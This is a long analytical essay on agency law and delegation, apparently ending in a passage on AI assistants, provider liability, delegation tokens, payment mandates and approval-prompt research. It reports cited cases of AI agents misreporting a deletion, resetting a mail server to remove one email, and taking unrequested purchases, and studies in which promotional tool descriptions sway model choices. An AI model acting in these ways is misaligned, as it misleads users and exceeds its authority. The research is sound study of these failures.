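Article 398 of Switzerland's *Code of Obligations* requires agents to act in person unless the principal has authorised delegation, circumstances compel it or custom allows it. Under article 399, an agent who delegates without authority is liable for the third party's actions as if they were the agent's own. An agent with authority to delegate is liable only for a lack of due diligence in "selecting and instructing the third party".

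A travel agent might choose an excellent booking company but fail to instruct it properly, for example by forgetting to mention that the traveller uses a wheelchair. The Swiss text clearly covers this mistake, and the German phrase "fault in connection with the transfer" probably does too. Neither text mentions supervising the substitute afterwards, whereas British and American trustees must keep their delegates under review.

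Swiss mandates can be paid, so article 399 applies to professionals directly rather than by analogy. Swiss courts have been less willing to excuse agents who bring in a substitute to benefit their own business, and Koller takes a similar view of the German banks.

### The principal's direct claim

Under Article 1994 of the French code, the principal can sue the substitute directly "in all cases", whether or not the appointment was authorised and even when the agent is not liable. Calico Printers could not sue the foreign bank in England for lack of privity, but might have been able to under a rule like this.

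The Swiss claim is worded more narrowly. Article 399 lets the principal enforce the claims that the agent holds against the third party. The principal therefore seems to have the same rights as the agent, and may be bound by any limit on liability that the agent accepted. Article 401 adds some protection if the agent goes bankrupt. Claims that the agent acquired in their own name on the principal's behalf pass to the principal once the principal has met their own obligations to the agent.

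Section 664 gives German principals no direct claim, so courts and scholars have had to construct one. Koller and Faust describe two main methods. A court can treat the contract between the customer's bank and the intermediary bank as also protecting the customer, who can then sue the intermediary directly. The Federal Court of Justice has done this several times. Alternatively, the customer's bank can claim the customer's loss from the intermediary and assign that claim to the customer. Under either method, the intermediary cannot avoid liability by arguing that the bank that hired it lost nothing.

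Customers can have a miserable time pursuing these claims. They may not know which bank made the mistake. They might sue one intermediary, learn during the trial that it had passed the order to another, and have to start again, possibly in a distant court, risking new legal costs each time. Their own bank has done nothing wrong and has little reason to hurry. Koller and Faust admit that this picture is extreme, but each extra company in the chain makes it more likely. A direct claim is also worth very little if the substitute has no money.

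### Watson v Sachs

South African private law grew out of Roman-Dutch law and has absorbed much English law. The country's highest court at the time considered sub-agents in a dispute over a used BMW.

Sachs wanted to sell a BMW and gave it to Marcus, who ran a car auction business. The bidding did not reach the reserve price, so Marcus passed the job to Watson, a car salesman. Watson sold the car in July 1992 for 43,000 rand. His commission was 1,500 rand, but he also kept almost all the rest, saying that Marcus owed him around 40,000 rand from other dealings. The judge who first heard the case ordered Watson to pay Sachs 41,500 rand, holding that a sub-agent in Watson's position had a fiduciary duty to account to the owner.

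The appeal court disagreed. Van Heerden (1994), in *Watson v Sachs*, wrote for a unanimous court that permission to appoint a sub-agent does not by itself oblige the sub-agent to hand the proceeds to the principal. He assumed that Marcus had permission to appoint Watson, which would give Watson a contractual link with Sachs and the power to bind Sachs to a sale. Whether Watson also had to pay the price to Sachs depended on the terms of both Sachs's mandate to Marcus and Marcus's mandate to Watson.

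Van Heerden accepted that a principal might agree to give up any claim against the agent and recover the money only from the sub-agent. If the agent had meanwhile told the sub-agent to account to the agent, the principal could not recover from the sub-agent and would have nobody to sue.

Watson said that Marcus had asked him to sell the car on Marcus's behalf and send Marcus the proceeds. The court could not reject this on the written evidence, so it sent the case to trial. Van Heerden treated secret profits separately. In English law, a principal can recover a secret commission from a sub-agent even if the two have no full contract, and Van Heerden thought South African law might well recognise the same duty.

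Sachs would have had an easier time under the French article, because its direct claim does not depend on what the agent and the substitute agreed. The Swiss article might have helped him less, because he would have been enforcing Marcus's claim, and Watson could have tried to set off Marcus's debts against it.

### A model rule for Europe

The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules for European private law that scholars published in 2009, allows an agent under a mandate to subcontract without the principal's consent unless the contract requires personal performance. The subcontractor must be competent, and the agent remains responsible for the performance. The rules are binding only if a legislature or the parties adopt them. They suit commercial agents better than section 664 does, because the agent can use whatever help the job needs and the principal can still complain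 to the agent they hired.

The table compares the rules that apply when an agent passes the task itself to someone else. An agent who only uses a helper is fully liable in Germany, as described above.

| System | May the agent pass the task on? | Agent's liability if it was allowed | Principal's direct claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Not in case of doubt | Fault in the transfer only; disputed for paid agents | None in section 664; courts allow some claims |
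| France | At the agent's own risk unless the principal gave the power | Only if the agent chose someone notoriously incapable or insolvent | Yes, in all cases |
| Switzerland | Only with authority, by necessity or by custom | Care in selecting and instructing | Yes, by enforcing the agent's claims |
| South Africa | With express or implied consent | Depends on the main mandate | For sale proceeds, only if the terms of both mandates allow it |
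| Draft Common Frame of Reference | Yes, unless the contract requires personal performance | Full responsibility for performance | None in the subcontracting rule |
| Common law | Only with consent or under another exception | Full for a sub-agent; own fault only if the helper is the principal's own agent | Rarely in contract in England; sometimes in negligence or for disloyalty |

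## Whether an AI assistant or its provider owes these duties

An AI assistant can do much of a human agent's work, but it cannot legally be an agent because agency is a relationship between persons. Software cannot make an agreement, own property or pay damages. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission on Princeton researcher Inyoung Cheong's website, adds that programming software to behave dutifully does not give it a legal duty.

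The provider is a company, so it can owe duties and pay damages for breaching them. But it may never have agreed to act for the user or under the user's control. It could argue that it only supplies a program that the user runs, so a bad hotel booking would be the user's own mistake, like a wrong formula in a spreadsheet. Civil law raises much the same problem, since a company that agreed only to supply software has not accepted a mandate.

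### Assent, control and acting on the user's behalf

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) offers a way around this problem for assistants that make purchases. The customer could be the principal and the provider the agent, which would make the provider liable under ordinary agency law. The assistant would then be only the tool the provider uses to do the work. *Agents Aren't Agents* criticizes the agency analogy but agrees that the provider is the only plausible agent, and argues that the provider should be fully responsible for what the software does.

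The user assents to this arrangement by asking for a hotel room. When the provider assents is less clear, since none of its employees reads the request. But the American Law Institute's definition of agency includes an agent who "otherwise consents", so a company could perhaps consent in advance by advertising an assistant that books hotels and letting it accept the job. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describe services that can "take actions on your behalf". Anthropic could reply that this phrase only describes what its software does, and that the same terms make users responsible for every action.

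Control is more difficult. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a later paper by Cheong, Hua and colleagues that shares some text with the anonymous one, argues that control over an assistant is spread across the trained model, the provider's hidden instructions, the tools and the safety filters. The user can't see or change any of these. But a principal only needs the right to direct the agent's work. A client can tell a solicitor to stop, even with no say in the solicitor's education or the firm's internal rules. An assistant's user can likewise set a budget, change the dates halfway through or call off the trip.

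The provider's instructions may still override the user's. Human agents may also refuse unlawful instructions, so a rule against helping with fraud does not rule out agency. A rule to prefer partner hotels is more of a problem because it takes away a choice the user would expect to control.

Whether the assistant acts on the user's behalf depends on the task. *Agents Aren't Agents* finds no agency when someone uses ChatGPT to research cheap flights, because the assistant does nothing that affects a third party. If a traveller asks Alaska Airlines' own assistant to book a flight, the traveller is at best the third party, because the assistant is the airline's. But a fictional literary agency, LitAI, might be an author's agent even if its software did all the pitching to publishers.

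The paper also finds no agency when the programming assistant Cursor updates a user's blog, because Cursor works under the user's name. This reasoning is odd, since agents routinely act in the principal's name. An assistant that books a room in the user's name with the user's money seems to meet this part of the definition easily.

The argument that a provider is the user's agent is fairly strong when its assistant buys things for the user, but weak when the assistant only answers questions.

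### Whether agency duties suit AI

Cheong and colleagues reject the analogy even for assistants that buy things. They claim that a principal-agent relationship is hard to establish, that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the usual ways of holding agents accountable do not work.

Much of their evidence concerns disclosure and care. In one experiment they cite, an AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted some names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the text of the current session. In another study, the same model used up to 30 times as many tokens, the units of text that users often pay for, in one run of a coding task as in another. An agent whose usage varies this much cannot give its principal a reliable cost estimate. A test of 14 leading agents found that their reliability had not kept pace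 with their gains in accuracy over 18 months. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

These failures occurred in systems from early 2026 or before, and Cheong and colleagues accept that this may change within a year. A person can also still owe a legal duty to do a job properly even if they are unable to, as the architects did in *Moresk Cleaners*. If an assistant cannot reliably book a hotel, its provider should say so or stop offering the service.

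Cheong and colleagues have a better point about the standard of care. Courts judge a surgeon or broker against other members of the profession, using licensing rules and earlier malpractice cases. AI agents have no such profession. Benchmarks rank models, but they do not set a minimum standard for booking a trip. A judge could start with what a competent human travel agent would have done. That standard might be too lenient for tasks like comparing hotels, since software can check 50 in the time a person takes to check one, and too strict for others.

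Accountability is a problem because software has no money, career or freedom to lose. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) similarly argues that the usual solutions to agency problems, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, "might not be effective" for agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act at unprecedented speed and scale. He uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems with information, discretion and loyalty. He asks, for example, whether an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform may pass some of the work to other agents. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

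But incentives can work on the provider, which has money and a reputation to lose. Monitoring is easier in one respect, because the provider's application can record every tool call, whereas a human broker's phone calls may leave no trace. Kolt's point about scale is harder to answer, because a provider can record a million bookings but its staff cannot review them all before the money is spent.

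Cheong and colleagues argue that it is also hard to prove which company in the supply chain caused a failure. This is a serious obstacle for a user suing the model developer. It matters less in a claim against a provider that is the user's agent, because an agent is responsible for the sub-agents it brings in and can then make its own claims against them.

They also doubt that courts could use *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Judges decide what falls within that scope partly by looking for private motives, which software does not have. *Agents Aren't Agents* makes the same observation but draws a more useful conclusion. If software never acts for purposes of its own, it is more natural to treat everything it does as within the scope of its work and hold the provider fully responsible.

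*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more optimistic about the common law because courts have already seen so many variations of such disputes. In its example, someone hired to move furniture hits a car while stopping for packing tape and a lottery ticket. Liability may depend heavily on the facts, but judges know which facts to look for.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They argue that applying the law directly is not the best way to understand or manage AI agents, and ask how engineers could meet the specification. Part of their answer is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, which can limit what an assistant is able to do. They would also make loyalty one of the aims of training.

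This might prevent more losses than lawsuits would, but some bookings will still go wrong, and a well-designed API does not determine whether the user or the provider pays for the replacement room.

*Agents Aren't Agents* also warns that the analogy misleads consumers, who may assume that an AI agent is their legal agent and owes them loyalty. The warning is sensible, particularly since most of the work assistants do is not covered by anything like the licensing rules that protect the clients of lawyers or estate agents. But it does not show that the provider owes nothing, because a user who is wrong to expect loyalty from the software could still be right to expect it from the company.

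### Shadow principals

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market AI agents, because they have a persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete, influence over what an agent does while it is supposedly acting for the user. Lee claims that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with these companies and that their presence undermines the law's goals. Lee proposes reworking the existing tools rather than abandoning them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had used the same term a few months earlier for developers, platform providers and advertisers.

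Agency law already covers some cases of divided loyalty. An agent may serve several principals if they all give informed consent. In *De Bussche v Alt*, the court made a sub-agent give up the profit he made by buying the ship he was supposed to sell. A provider that builds its own assistant and steers users towards its partners looks much like an ordinary agent with a conflict of interest.

Lee's objection is stronger when a separate model developer has shaped the assistant's preferences. The user has no contract with the developer and may not know which company it is. Even the provider may not know that the model tends to favour certain sellers, in which case it cannot disclose this or ask for the user's consent.

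### Terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms for these four products on April 19, 2026. He distinguished four postures a provider can take.

| Posture | What the terms do | Examples in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Express disclaimer | Deny agency, partnership or fiduciary status, or call the parties independent contractors | OpenAI's and xAI's business terms |
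| Implicit risk allocation | Leave most of the risk with the user without denying agency | The consumer terms for all four products |
| Silence or ambiguity | Contain neither a denial nor strong clauses on risk | No strong example among the four |
| Express acceptance | Accept defined duties, such as loyalty and care | None of the four |

None of the providers expressly denies in its consumer terms that it is the user's agent. OpenAI states that it and its customers "are not legal partners or agents", but only in its agreement for businesses. Greenwood's earlier drafts confused that agreement with the consumer terms. Each provider's position was the same whether or not the user paid for a subscription.

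The consumer terms protect the providers less directly. Anthropic tells users not to rely on its assistant's actions without independently confirming their accuracy, and Google tells them not to rely on its services for professional advice. Both companies also cap their liability, Anthropic at the greater of $100 or the last six months' fees, and Google at the greater of $200 or the last twelve months' fees. If courts enforced those caps, someone who paid $20 a month and lost $700 on a hotel could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from Google.

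OpenAI has added a clause on agentic features to its terms since the survey. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such changes, dates the clause to September 30, 2026, and it was still in OpenAI's November version. It requires users to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. They must also monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider.

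When ConductAtlas copied the terms in October, the main ChatGPT terms were still the January 2026 version and the Claude terms were still the October 2025 version. Greenwood's findings on Gemini and Grok date from April.

OpenAI's new clause does not deny agency either, and part of it supports the case for agency. Users decide "what access, authority, and instructions" to give the assistant, which is close to the control a principal has over an agent. Even the rule that users are responsible for the assistant's transactions fits agency, because a principal must normally pay for authorised purchases but may still have a claim against the agent for buying badly.

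### Whether disclaimers settle the matter

Greenwood argues that terms like these close off the most natural route to fiduciary duties because they prevent an agency relationship from forming. This seems too strong, since on DeMott's account even an express denial cannot undo an agency that the contract otherwise creates. Consumer terms that contain no such denial can hardly prevent one.

Disclaimers are better at limiting what an agent has to do or pay. *Agents Aren't Agents* cites a 2007 case for the principle that parties can modify fiduciary duties by contract if the principal consents, and Calico Printers lost its claim against Barclays because a clause excluded liability. But both disputes were between businesses. Consumers accept standard terms without a chance to negotiate, and courts may refuse to enforce a term that removes the basic duty of good faith. As the paper notes, this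 standard is vague and going to court is expensive. Anthropic's terms acknowledge that some of their disclaimers may not apply where the law forbids them.

Some software companies want to be agents. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an American appeals court extended attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, to an outsider who acted as the lawyer's agent and whose help the lawyer needed. Greenwood finds that companies selling software to law firms often agree to be agents in a limited role so that their customers can keep this protection. A provider can therefore consent to be an agent even when software performs most of the work. Consumer AI companies have had less commercial reason to do so.

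### Duties that do not depend on agency

A provider that is not an agent still has a contract with the user. It promises little in the written terms, but the law can add duties. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform a consumer service with reasonable care and skill, and the business cannot exclude that duty. A court would first have to decide whether an assistant is a service or digital content, which has its own rules on quality. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to people living in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, so a British user's contract with OpenAI differs from an American's.

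The user could also sue for negligence, using *Henderson v Merrett* to argue that the provider offered a skill and knew the user would rely on it. Clauses telling users not to rely on an assistant seem well designed to defeat this argument. They are less convincing when the assistant has already spent the money, because the user had no chance to check the purchase first. American courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties to a contract.

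Desai and Riedl mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot was anyone's agent. The decision is only a partial guide to assistants that deal with other companies, because the passenger was dealing with the airline's own chatbot about the airline's own fares.

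Consumer law has other gaps. Cheong and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability for defective products with presumptions that help claimants who lack evidence. The directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but not purely financial losses such as an overpriced hotel room. Greenwood treats section 10(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, as a duty that providers cannot contract out of. The section lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. This rule fits a traveller who types the wrong date into a booking site better than one whose assistant chose the wrong date.

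American law also prohibits deceptive business practices. A provider that advertised the best available price while favouring hotels that paid commission would risk breaking that law, whether or not it was legally the user's agent.

None of these rules fully replaces the duty of loyalty. Under that duty, De Bussche recovered Alt's profit even though he had already received his asking price. A claim for breach of contract or negligence usually requires a loss, so a provider that was not a fiduciary might be able to keep a $50 hotel commission if it had not misled the user or broken a disclosure rule.

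### Instruments, suppliers, sub-agents and substitutes

If the provider is the user's agent, what it owes also depends on the role of the outside service.

An instrument is something the assistant operates, such as a currency converter. It makes no decisions for the user, so the provider is responsible for choosing a suitable one and using it properly. A supplier, such as a hotel, sells something on its own account, and nobody expects it to recommend a cheaper competitor.

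A service that takes on part of the provider's own job may instead be a sub-agent or a substitute. A sub-agent roughly corresponds to the helper in civil law. The nearest common-law equivalent of a substitute is a company that the provider appoints as the user's own agent.

| Role | Whom it acts for | What the provider answers for | What the service owes the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Nobody; the assistant operates it | Choosing and using it properly | Usually only what its own terms promise |
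| Supplier | Itself | Care in choosing it and making the deal | What it sold, on the agreed terms |
| Sub-agent | The user, through the provider | Its own faults and the sub-agent's | Often loyalty, and sometimes care |
| Substitute | The user | Care in choosing it and, in Switzerland, instructing it | The duties of an agent, though the user's direct claim varies by country |

These labels apply to the company behind the service. *Agents Aren't Agents* explains that an AI program cannot be a sub-agent because a sub-agent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests before those of the agent who appointed it. The company that runs an AI booking agent can meet both requirements.

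The wording of a contract may not settle an app's role. OpenAI's developer terms describe apps as "third-party experiences", and its user terms add that OpenAI neither develops nor verifies them. That makes an app sound like a supplier the user picked from a catalogue. The description fits less naturally if the assistant chose the app, handed over the user's money and asked it to find a good room.

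If the provider is not an agent, the service cannot be its sub-agent or substitute, because the provider has no task as an agent to pass on. The service might still be the user's own agent, or a supplier.

The company in the hotel example charged $640 for a room when an equivalent one cost $560, then became insolvent without paying the hotel. If it was reselling rooms, it was a supplier and the extra $80 was its margin. The provider is then responsible only if its assistant chose or dealt with the company carelessly. If the company was a sub-agent, it should have looked for a better price and passed the user's money to the hotel, and the provider is responsible for both failures unless its terms validly exclude this. If the company was a substitute, the user has a claim against it, but it is insolvent, and the user can claim against the provider only if the provider chose it poorly.

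## When the assistant must ask before passing a task on

If the provider is the user's agent, it needs the user's permission to hand over work that involves judgment. Users seldom think to give or refuse that permission. For example, a user who asks the assistant to arrange a trip gives it a goal and perhaps a budget, and the assistant must infer from these whether it may bring in another company or should ask first.

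### A test for tool calls

The common-law exceptions for mechanical acts, custom, necessity and consent suggest asking, for any tool call, whether the outside service chooses anything for the user and whether it can spend the user's money or commit the user to a contract.

The assistant doesn't need to ask before using a currency converter, because every accurate converter gives the same result and the user has no reason to care which one it uses. A hotel search involves slightly more discretion, since the search company decides which hotels appear first. But anyone who asks for a hotel expects the assistant to search for one, and the assistant or the user still makes the final choice, so custom is enough to imply consent.

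If the service will decide what to buy, or can bind the user to a purchase of its choosing, the assistant should first get the user's express consent to the handover itself, not just to its goal.

It is hard to argue that users already expect one company's AI agent to hire another's, so a provider can't easily rely on custom, even though human travel agents often book through other companies. That may change. Necessity is also a weaker excuse than it was for De Bussche's agents in Asia, who had to write letters to their principal, because an assistant can message the user in seconds. A real emergency would be something like the last room in town becoming available while the user is on a plane.

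### The three steps of the work trip

The user in the hotel example asked for a work trip costing less than $1,200. The assistant can take the first step, searching for flights and rooms, without asking for further permission.

The second step is buying the $410 flight. The airline is a supplier, so the assistant is using its own authority to buy, not passing it on. A request to "arrange" a trip probably includes that authority, but a request to "find" one would not.

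In the third step, the assistant lets another company's booking agent choose the room and charge $640 for it. The assistant should have asked the user first, because a budget shows how much the user was willing to spend but doesn't show that they were willing to let another company choose the room. If the assistant had chosen the room itself and used the company only to complete the reservation, the case for implied consent would be much stronger.

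The wording of the question also matters. A user who clicks "allow" might be permitting the provider to use the booking company as a helper, or appointing the company as their own agent. On the second reading, the provider would be liable only for its own faults, so the user could lose a claim through a careless click. That is a good reason to require the "precise proof" of *Calico Printers* before finding an appointment, and to read an ambiguous prompt only as permission to use a helper.

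### Access tokens and narrowing credentials

An assistant usually connects to a user's account on another service through OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access without sharing a password. The user approves a list of permissions, and the assistant receives an access token that allows only certain actions (its scope) and normally expires. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is there to consent and that the permission goes only from one application to one service. Both assumptions fail when an assistant brings in a booking agent while the user is asleep.

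An OAuth 2.0 extension called token exchange lets the assistant obtain a token with narrower permissions for the booking agent. The standard allows this token to name each agent in turn, so the claim in *AIP* (2026) that it has no record of the original chain of authorisation is too strong. However, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that token exchange does not record the limits set at each handover and has no way to pause and ask the user.

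*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens whose permissions can stay the same or shrink at each handover but never grow. An assistant with a token for $1,200 of travel could give the booking agent a token that covers a single Chicago hotel booking of at most $700 and expires in ten minutes. A checkpoint in front of the payment tool would examine the whole delegation chain and refuse a $900 room.

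It would accept the $640 room even though an equivalent one cost $560. Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens do not control which permitted actions an agent chooses or how often it repeats them. The proposal also leaves out approval prompts and the cancellation of individual tokens, so it relies on short expiry times to limit damage.

Liu and colleagues propose adding the missing pause by letting the server that issues tokens stop a handover and show the user which agent will receive the power, what it may do and whether it belongs to another organisation's systems. They recommend asking the user if the agent is new to them, if the operation is high-risk, such as a financial transaction, or if the handover crosses into another organisation's systems. The hotel handover would probably meet all three conditions. The server may skip the question if the user's standing authorisation already covers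 the case. This is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires on December 8, 2026 unless someone updates it.

The sample token shows how a permission can pass beyond the agent the user approved. The user confirmed "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The first agent then delegated inventory operations to a second, which delegated a stock check to a third. Every signature could be valid, but nothing in the record shows that anyone told the user about the other two agents.

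Users' signatures have a similar limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) has the user sign a token listing what the agent may do, partly to ensure that they "knowingly granted" those powers. The signature is good evidence that the user's key was used to sign the token, but it doesn't show that the user read it, since people often sign things without reading them.

### Purchase mandates

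Payment protocols record permission to buy. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed permissions called mandates, which are closer to purchase orders than to the mandate contracts of civil law. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

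A user who is present approves the final basket, while one who will be away approves conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The agent then signs the final purchase when it finds something that meets those conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants before the user leaves. The merchant checks the purchase against the conditions and can bring the user back if it is unsure.

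The user gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model. This stops the assistant from approving its own request. But AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows the provider to run that screen and sign the mandate with its own key. That may satisfy a merchant, but in a dispute between the user and the provider, the proof of consent would come from the provider.

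AP2 also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another "outside the scope of the current specification". If the booking company sells the room itself, the mandates can show that the user authorised a $640 payment to it, but not yet that the user agreed to let the company act as a second shopping agent and choose the room.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Most of the evidence on permission prompts comes from coding assistants, which ask before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone is not very worrying.

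The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The people who click fastest may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts. Still, 17% is a poor result even for testers who had seen few prompts.

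A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about AI agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and prompts that did not make a command's effects clear played a part in 31. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so these counts do not measure how risky it is to switch prompts off.

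Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like the user in the hotel example. 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions and left the rest to the participant. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

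| Design | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst mainly because people mostly used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The standing rules' shortfall against that group was statistically reliable, but their shortfall against automated review was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone, so the assignment was not fully random.

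In this study, the group with the most prompts blocked the most unwanted actions. That does not contradict Anthropic's results, because 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

The content of a prompt seems to matter at least as much as the number of prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. One such request was to send an approved auditor a file containing data the user had said not to share. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. That fell to 32.5% when the prompt included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% when it organised the same facts around the consequences. The difference between the last two figures might be due to chance.

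With the better prompts, which spelled out the consequences, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, and approvals of legitimate requests dropped from 91.7% to 85.8%. Few people would put up with prompts like that for every tool call, so an assistant should save them for decisions that matter.

### Standing permissions

An assistant that asks about everything is of little use, because a user who has to approve each search, fare and form might as well book the trip themselves. Standing permissions are the obvious solution, and the law allows a principal to authorise a type of delegation in advance. The difficulty is deciding what the permission should depend on.

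Categories such as "spending money" are easy to understand but broad. In Yan's study, that category included both a ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they had not requested. Software can also put a tool in the wrong category. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the classifier missed 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked.

A spending limit is easier to enforce, and a token can carry it from one agent to the next. But it caps the loss without specifying what the user wants. Almost any useful limit would have allowed the $25 lounge pass, and the overpriced room was within the user's budget.

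Reversibility is a sensible third condition. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems make it clearer whether an action can be undone. An assistant could buy a refundable ticket without asking but check before buying a non-refundable one. However, a refund depends on the company being able to pay it. The booking company in the example became insolvent, so a free cancellation policy would not have brought the $640 back. A user also cannot take back passport details once another company has them.

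The three conditions work better together, with a separate rule for handovers. An assistant could search freely and make refundable purchases for the requested task, up to a limit, from sellers it has chosen itself. It would ask before letting a new company choose for the user or hold their money. Once the user has agreed, a standing permission could cover the same company for similar bookings until a set date. The user should grant it deliberately, because Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Providers may not be able to set these rules alone, since a US Senate bill would limit onward delegation and the European Law Institute has drafted a rule on confirmation.

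For the work trip, the assistant would need to ask one extra question. It would name the booking company, explain that the company will choose the room and take the payment, and give the maximum price and refund terms. The best time to ask is probably when the assistant presents its plan for the trip, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

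The user's approval of a company to handle a booking should cover only that company. The user has not agreed to trust anyone else the company might pass the booking to. Niyikiza's tokens offer a practical safeguard because the issuer can cap the number of handovers.

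## Care in choosing the outside service

An assistant that has the user's permission to bring in another company must still choose that company with care. In the hotel example, the assistant paid $640 to a company that later became insolvent, for a room equivalent to one that cost $560. That could be carelessness or bad luck, depending on what the assistant could have found out beforehand and how much effort it would have taken. A common-law agent may have to pay for a sub-agent's failure either way, but where an agent is liable only for fault in choosing, the user's whole claim can depend on whether the assistant was careless.

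### What an assistant can find out about a service

Assistants have many services to choose from. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) reports that public registries, the online directories where assistants and developers find tools, list tens of thousands of MCP servers. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) analysed the listings of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named "send_email".

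The service writes the listing that a model normally chooses from, so any other information has to come from somewhere else.

| What the assistant could look at | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Name, description and required inputs | The service |
| Position in a registry's list | The registry, though a service may be able to pay for a better place |
| Reviews and ratings | Customers, unless the service fakes them |
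| Past performance | Whoever kept the records, usually the registry or the provider |
| Operator's identity | The service makes the claim, but outsiders can check it |
| Operator's solvency | The operator files the accounts, which may be months old |

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) lists what a correct choice of tool should depend on. The assistant should look at what the tool really does, not just its name, and make sure it can supply the tool's inputs. It should also check that the tool has its advertised abilities and that the task calls for them, that no earlier step is missing, that the data is up to date, and that the tool is neither too narrow nor too broad for the job. These are sensible checks for deciding whether a tool can do the job, but they don't cover the provider's finances, so a booking company could pass them all and still be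 close to insolvency.

### Sales talk in tool descriptions

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing and changed the description of one. In one test, they added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the unedited one in 10.5%. A tool described as "actively maintained" was used over four times as often as an identical tool without that phrase. Such claims are easy to make, and the models had no evidence that they were true.

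Newer models, at least small ones, have the same weakness. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Combining four kinds of unverifiable praise raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, had about the same effect as a single superlative like "world-class".

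Praise matters more if it can lead a model to choose a tool that cannot do the job, so Wang also praised tools of that kind. Neither model ever chose one that covered the wrong region or language. But when a numerical limit was too low, such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. A travel assistant with this weakness would notice that a service only books hotels in Europe, but it might miss a $200 cap on refunds.

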